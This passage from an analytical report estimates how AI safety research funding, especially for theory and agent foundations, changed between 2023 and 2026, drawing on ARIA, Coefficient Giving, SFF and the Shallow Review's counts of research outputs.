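ARIA funded the project "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety" through ALTER, the nonprofit where Kosoy directs AI research, but has not published an amount or a duration. If ARIA had divided the £3.5 million it budgeted for the first year of theory equally among its 22 projects, Kosoy's project would have received about £160,000. ARIA listed the project as closed by September 2026.

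The grant fitted ARIA's purpose because Kosoy's incomplete descriptions are a way to reason with ranges of probability, which ARIA wanted its languages to express. They also resemble Ammann's world models, which are vague but never wrong. ARIA was therefore funding mathematics for its gatekeeper, and it would be a stretch to call the grant a bet on agent foundations as such.

In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding request on Manifund, Kosoy reported spending about $400,000 in the previous year. The money came from ARIA, SFF, MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund (which mostly makes small grants to individuals) and a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and a randomly chosen one decides where it goes. Kosoy did not say how much each gave. CORAL then consisted of Kosoy and Appel, and the request, which was to fund a third researcher for about a year, raised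 nothing.

Kosoy lists a May 2024 paper on infra-Bayesian bandits, among the simplest problems of learning to choose, but it came out before ARIA's programme was under way. A series of video lectures followed in October 2024, and a paper on infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory in April 2025. Kosoy does not say which funder paid for what, so the April paper is only the most likely research result of the ARIA grant. This work advances learning theory but does not yet provide a way to train a safe AI, which would be a lot to expect from two people in a year or two.

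### Did funders stop at the edge of prosaic alignment?

The theoretical research that attracted large sums usually had an identifiable use. Singular learning theory might explain why training produces one model rather than another. Research on debate might help people supervise trained models, and the mathematics that ARIA funds is meant to help engineers verify software. These examples could suggest that funders diversified only into work close to prosaic alignment.

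ARIA's category theorists don't fit this claim well. Much of their mathematics has no more to do with language models than Kosoy's does, and ARIA set aside more for one year of this work than SFF recommended for agent foundations in 2025. The Alignment Project also paid Bergemann and Morris to study agents with unknown goals, and their theorems don't depend on how the agents are built.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's first major award, described in its *Announcements*, was $500,000 for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that develops game theory for advanced AI agents. Another funder added $3 million. The combined $3.5 million is about twice SFF's 2025 total for agent foundations, but the award probably predates 2023, so it is weak evidence about recent diversification.

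Funders were evidently willing to go beyond language models when researchers in an established discipline could vouch for the work. Economists can judge a paper on mechanism design, and computer scientists can judge a verification method. Agent foundations mostly lacks such a discipline. Kosoy's work is a partial exception, because her research for CORAL is also her doctoral research in learning theory at the Technion in Israel. This may help explain why her group found so many different funders.

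### Too slow, or judged by the wrong test?

MIRI's decision is the best evidence that agent foundations lost on its merits. MIRI's leaders knew the subject, had money and were under no pressure to publish quickly, yet they stopped the work. SFF's evaluators in 2025 also included people who could follow the arguments, and agent foundations still received only a twentieth of the money. The two judgments are not fully independent, though, because Soares was one of those evaluators.

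MIRI's verdict was about the speed of research, and Demski thought that secrecy had cut MIRI's researchers off from outside feedback and slowed them down significantly. If he was right, a more open group could have done more in the same time.

The other explanation is that funders used criteria that favour work with early results. In a retrospective on its seminar, AFFINE argued that funding and status reward legible work, and that most training programmes want output within months. As a result, it said, newcomers adopt somebody else's view of the problem too early and move to easier but less important questions. AFFINE had an interest in saying this because it was raising money for slower work, but Open Philanthropy's high bar for agent foundations and Schmidt Sciences' dislike of open-ended exploration support part of its argument.

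The quantity of early output does not explain who got the money. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 30 outputs across agent foundations and three closely related lines of work, including Kosoy's, but only four for asymptotic guarantees, the kind of proof that Resolution wants for debate. These counts are rough, since the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and a reader complained that the entry on AE Studio contained invented titles. Agent foundations researchers were still clearly producing work, but they lacked a result that people outside the subject could use.

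Funding totals don't show whether agent foundations would eventually succeed, because slow research does badly when judged by early results either way. SFF's grants suggest that the choice of funder mattered. In 2025 SFF recommended $276,000 for Timaeus and six times as much for agent foundations, while Open Philanthropy gave Timaeus about $2 million that year and discouraged most applicants from proposing agent foundations.

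### Resolution's team

Resolution listed agent foundations among its interests at launch and has hired for it. Gillen's team of five is small beside the 40 to 80 staff Resolution wants, but it adds substantially to spending on the field. If all five earn at least the $236,000 minimum that Resolution offered philosophers, their salaries come to about $1.2 million a year. At the $450,000 average cost assumed earlier for Resolution's staff, the team would cost $2.25 million, more than SFF's whole recommendation for 2025. Coefficient Giving may therefore have become the largest funder of agent foundations without choosing any of the projects.

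Resolution's founders expect that some deep ideas from agent foundations "can be applied more prosaically on top of existing LLM approaches", perhaps combined with methods for supervising models. The team could come under pressure to work on these nearer-term applications first, as happened with much of the theory that funders supported elsewhere.

The team's arrival also reopens the question MIRI gave up on. In 2024, when MIRI was about to drop its agent foundations researchers, one supporter drafted an open letter arguing that the field should be ready for when AI could help with the research. AI can now help with proofs, but much of agent foundations consists of working out what to prove, and Demski described the bottleneck in AI safety as confusion about basic concepts such as human values.

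## Did the share of research outside the mainstream grow?

Theory received perhaps seven times as much money in 2026 as in 2023, but spending on mainstream alignment research also grew fast. Excluding AI companies' own spending, theory's share of funding was very roughly 10 per cent in 2023 and 12 per cent in 2026, a difference smaller than the likely error. Including ARIA's mathematics and LawZero would raise the 2026 share to about 21 per cent. Nobody publishes a yearly breakdown of the field, so these figures combine incomplete lists with guesses.

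### Why totals mislead

A line of research can attract much more money even as its share of total funding falls. If funding for theory grew from $10 million to $40 million while funding for the rest of the field grew from $90 million to $460 million, theory's share would fall from 10 to 8 per cent.

A single share also says little about how varied the rest of the field is. For that, economists who study markets use a measure that works equally well for research, the effective number of lines:

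1 ÷ (the sum of the squared shares)

If three lines of research receive 80, 10 and 10 per cent of the money, the squared shares add up to 0.66 and the effective number of lines is 1.5. If they receive 60, 20 and 20 per cent, it is 2.3. Equal shares would give 3.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a separate line. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts papers and posts into 74 lines of research under seven headings. Leaving out its separate lists for AI companies, the totals are:

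| Heading | Papers and posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and controlling models' behaviour | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Tests of models | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Systems of several AIs, and whose values to follow | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or align AI | 25 | 3% |
| Safety by design, including guarantees and Scientist AI | 13 | 2% |

The effective number is 42 if each of the 74 lines counts separately and 4.5 if each heading counts as one line. It is 1.5 if the first three headings and the work on using AI to align AI count as a single mainstream. Someone could therefore use the same list to argue that the field is very varied or very narrow. Comparing two years is meaningful only if the categories stay the same.

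### What the lists of papers show

Arb Research changed its categories between its 2024 and 2025 reviews, but a few kept roughly the same definition. The table compares how many outputs each of these had in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* and in the 2025 review.

| Line of research | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | 5 | 6 |
| ARC's work on predicting networks from their internals | 5 | 5 |
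| How different minds come to share concepts | 3 | 10 |
| AI control | 5 | 22 |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar tools | 17 | 44 |

The three theoretical lines grew from 13 outputs to 21, while the two mainstream lines tripled from 22 to 66. This suggests that theory's share was shrinking up to November 2025, when the second review's coverage ends. That was before most of the Alignment Project's grants began and Resolution existed.

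The comparison is weak evidence because the reviewers searched much more thoroughly in 2025. They searched systematically for papers that used terms such as "AI alignment", and their list grew from about 300 links to about 800. This kind of search probably finds more experiments by academics than posts by independent theorists. The reviewers acknowledged that they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that people can already write papers about. A theorist who spends two years on a definition would add nothing to the list in the first year. Some papers also appear under several headings, and a short post counts the same as a major theorem.

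### How many people work on theory?

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* also estimates full-time staff. Its estimates for eight of its nine theoretical lines of research add up to between 14 and 73 people, and it gives none for the ninth, agent foundations. The range is wide because most of the estimates are just "1-10". Even 73 people would be about a seventh of the more than 500 the review lists under "iterative alignment", which means improving a model's behaviour by training it on its outputs. The review estimates that another 100 to 200 people work on reverse-engineering neural networks.

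These estimates are too rough to show change over time. The 2024 review estimated that more than 1,000 people worked on iterative alignment, and it is very unlikely that half of them left within a year. The 2025 review estimates that between 1 and 10 people work on Scientist AI, although LawZero had more than 15 researchers at its launch that June. The reviewers spent only an hour or two on each entry and worked from public information.

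A separate public count from September 2025 covers organisations rather than lines of research. It lists 68 active technical groups with an estimated 620 full-time staff, about twice an estimate of roughly 300 for 2022. Of the 620, 22 (about 3.5 per cent) work at agent foundations groups, ARC, Timaeus or Simplex. The compiler found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites.

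That method misses much of what the new programmes paid for. It counts ARIA as one person, although ARIA funded 22 theory projects, mostly at universities. The list gives one Berkeley group 10 staff, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. It also includes one organisation twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. It uses the same staff figure for each group in every year, so it can't show whether theory's share of people has changed.

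### What the older money figures cover

The older totals don't separate theory from other work. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites estimates of about $9 million for all AI safety in 2017 and about $40 million in 2019. For 2020, it cites $10 million to $50 million for reducing risks from AI. The 2019 figure covers only money from the effective altruism movement, so the three totals can't be compared directly.

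The 2024 review is more useful because it lists publicly announced funding for individual lines and organisations in 2023 and 2024. Twenty of its larger entries add up to about $72 million:

| Kind of work | Funding, 2023–24 |
|---|---|
| ARC, Timaeus, Simplex and agent foundations | $2.7m |
| Game theory and related work at the Center on Long-Term Risk | $1.3m |
| Guaranteed safe AI, including ARIA's programme | More than $10m |
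| Mostly experimental or engineering work | $57.7m |

Theory's share is about 4 per cent counting only the first row, 6 per cent counting the first two and 20 per cent counting all three. The increase from 6 to 20 per cent depends on a single entry, for an approach whose largest programme later moved towards cybersecurity.

The amounts are also incomplete. The review gives $123,000 for Kosoy's agenda over the two years, but Kosoy later reported spending about $400,000 in one year. For several of the largest mainstream lines of research, including most interpretability work, the review gives only a guess such as "millions". Some amounts cover a whole organisation, so the figure for the Center for AI Safety includes money spent on things other than research.

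Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. This is the only published analysis of that spending for a single year. Transformer, which receives most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, did not list the grants it counted or divide them by kind of research. The funder's technical safety team awarded more than $150 million in 2025, over twelve times as much, but the team also funds work outside alignment and oversight, so some of the apparent growth comes from the wider definition.

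### A rough estimate for 2023 and 2026

A single-year estimate has to spread each grant over the period in which the recipient will spend it. Resolution could not spend all of its $160 million between July and December 2026. The table spreads the grant's $108 million base over four years, counts half a year's spending in 2026, and leaves out the conditional part.

| | 2023 | 2026 | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
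| Resolution | – | $14m | Half of one year's spending |
| Alignment Project, theory | – | $7m | £27m over two years; 40% for theory |
| MIRI's agent foundations team | $2m | – | About a third of MIRI's spending |
| Other theory groups, fellows and individuals | $3m | $15m | Guesses from known grants |
| **All theory** | **$5m** | **$36m** | |
| ARIA's mathematics and tools | – | $14m | £59m less £22m for cybersecurity, over 3.5 years |
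| LawZero | – | $12m | First $35m over three years |
| Mainstream, outside AI companies | $45m | $240m | Explained below |
| **Total** | **$50m** | **$302m** | |

The mainstream figure for 2023 is the yearly average from the 2024 review (about $29 million, from a total of $57.7 million) plus $16 million for grants the review missed. The figure for 2026 is based on the assumptions that Coefficient Giving's technical team awards $250 million this year, excluding Resolution, and that recipients spend each year's awards over two years. It is the sum of half the 2025 awards and half the 2026 awards, which is $200 million, plus an assumed $40 million from other funders.

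Theory's share then rises from 10 to 12 per cent. If ARIA and LawZero are included, the share outside the mainstream rises from 10 to 21 per cent, and the effective number of research lines rises from 1.2 to 1.5. This calculation counts theory as one line, the two design programmes together as a second, and the mainstream as a third.

The rise in theory's share is uncertain. If mainstream spending was $30 million to $80 million in 2023 and is $150 million to $400 million in 2026, theory's share was between 6 and 14 per cent in 2023 and is between 8 and 17 per cent in 2026. If mainstream spending in 2026 is more than about $300 million, theory's share has fallen since 2023, and a few large grants could push spending past that level. The broader share has probably grown. It is between 13 and 29 per cent in 2026, and only a small part of that range overlaps with the range for 2023.

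Theory's share of the money in 2026 depends heavily on how Resolution is counted. Without Resolution, the share would be less than 8 per cent. Counting Resolution's whole $160 million in 2026 would raise it to about 41 per cent, which is implausibly high.

Funding figures also overstate the growth in the number of people. Timaeus raised about $600,000 in 2023 and had six staff by early 2024, or roughly $100,000 per person. At the $450,000 average assumed earlier for Resolution's staff, the same money would pay for slightly more than one person. Better pay may attract or keep good theorists, but it does not increase the amount of research proportionally.

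### What happens if AI companies count?

Most alignment work at AI companies is mainstream, so including it makes the field look far more concentrated. Suppose the companies had 500 people on such work in 2023 and have 1,000 in 2026, and each person costs $1 million a year, including computing. Theory's share of all spending then rises from 0.9 to 2.8 per cent. Including ARIA and LawZero brings the 2026 share to 4.8 per cent, and the effective number of lines of research is only 1.1.

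On these assumptions, theory's share still grows, but from a very low base. It would have fallen only if the companies had increased their spending more than sevenfold. Their true spending is unknown, partly because there is no agreement on which employees to count. The 2024 review quotes a figure of 80 people for OpenAI's safety systems group but notes that many of them worked on preventing offensive language and copyright violations. Someone who trains a chatbot to follow instructions may be doing alignment research, product development or both.

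It is clearer what the companies research than how much they spend on it. The 2025 review estimates that safety teams make up less than 5 per cent of staff at each of five large AI companies. It lists teams at Anthropic for interpretability, control, evaluations, character and stress-testing, among others. It found no public alignment agenda at OpenAI and no named successor to the Superalignment team. Google DeepMind does more theoretical work than the others, including a group that uses causal models to work out an AI system's incentives, and researchers who prove results about debate.

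Companies have good reasons for this balance. They have the best models to experiment on and products that need fixing, and their experiments can influence the next release. However, a company can adopt an idea from outside the mainstream once it becomes practical, as Anthropic did with formal verification. Such work then looks less neglected, even if outside funders helped develop it.

### Movement towards quick results

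Some mainstream research has become less ambitious. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, gave up full reverse-engineering in 2025. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes the alternative as using lightweight tools on concrete safety problems and judging them by experimental results. The review's 2025 list has only three outputs under this heading and 33 under reverse-engineering. DeepMind's decision may have narrowed the mainstream, but it does not change theory's share in the estimate above, because interpretability was already part of the mainstream.

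Some of the largest grants also went to mostly experimental groups. FAR.AI, for example, does some research on formal safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), but it has mainly worked on finding weaknesses in existing models. The 2024 review lists about $10.3 million for FAR.AI across 2023 and 2024. The group planned to use its $30 million of commitments from 2025 to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a technical governance team, train more than 20 fellows a year and hold more events. So while theory was growing, mainstream organisations were also growing very fast.

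Regulation adds to the demand for tests of current models. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants totalling about $1.16 million. Roughly two-thirds of the money paid for evaluations and the rest for policy and coordination. The largest grant, $500,000, went to FAR.AI for tests of whether models manipulate people, which the EU's AI Office needed before it gained new enforcement powers in August. These grants were reasonable, since regulators can't wait for theorists to finish, but they funded work that is already mainstream.

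### Questions, disciplines and funders

Measured by funding, research questions have probably become more varied, especially if ARIA's mathematics and LawZero count as alignment research. The gain is uneven. Agent foundations received perhaps $3 million (6 per cent of the estimated total) in 2023, including funding for MIRI's team. In 2026 it may again receive about $3 million, but this would be only 1 per cent of the larger total. That figure assumes that SFF's support continues at the 2025 level and that Resolution's team costs about $1 million for half a year. The kinds of theory that gained most were closer to machine learning or to established academic fields.

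More disciplines are involved than in 2023, largely because of ARIA and the Alignment Project. Nobody publishes the backgrounds of all alignment researchers, so it is unknown whether newcomers from other disciplines make up a larger share of the field. Mainstream groups also hire physicists and mathematicians, and academics who do not describe their work as AI safety are easy to miss.

The number of funders grew, and their money seems to have become less concentrated. In one public tally of private funders, Coefficient Giving provides 72 per cent of all AI safety funding in 2025 ($400 million of $554 million) and an expected 56 per cent in 2026 (about $1 billion of $1.78 billion). The effective number of funders rises from 1.8 to 2.6. Many of these amounts are guesses, some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another, and most of the money pays for things other than alignment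 research. One of the expected newcomers, the OpenAI Foundation ($250 million), is not independent of the industry because it owns a large stake in OpenAI.

Theory seems to have moved the other way, becoming more dependent on one funder. If Coefficient Giving pays for Resolution and a third of the smaller theory projects, it provides about half of the funding for theory in 2026. In 2023 theory relied mostly on MIRI's reserves, SFF and small donors. Government programmes offset some of this dependence, but the Alignment Project has no second round this year and ARIA's programme ends in 2027. The money Canada and Germany have promised LawZero could make governments more important funders again, though mainly of one design.

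### How much would have happened anyway?

Some of this research would have gone ahead without the new programmes. Timaeus and the UK institute's alignment team were already doing much of what Resolution now does, and some of ARIA's grantees were already working on similar mathematics. The Alignment Project's grants to economists probably changed more, because prominent economists had little reason to study alignment when their usual funders were not asking for it.

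Suppose that, without the new programmes, $3 million of Resolution's $14 million in 2026 would still have gone to similar work elsewhere, other funders would have paid for a third of the Alignment Project's theory research, and about half of the smaller theory projects would have continued. Theory would then have had about $13 million instead of $36 million, and its share would have fallen from 10 per cent in 2023 to between 4 and 5 per cent. If the programmes caused only half as much extra research, the share would have fallen to about 8 per cent without them.

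On either assumption, the programmes' main effect was to keep theory's share from shrinking as the rest of the field grew. Their effect on research is harder to estimate than their effect on spending. When Resolution hires an experienced theorist from the UK institute, Resolution's output rises but the institute's may fall. A newcomer adds more to the field, but only after someone experienced has spent time teaching them.
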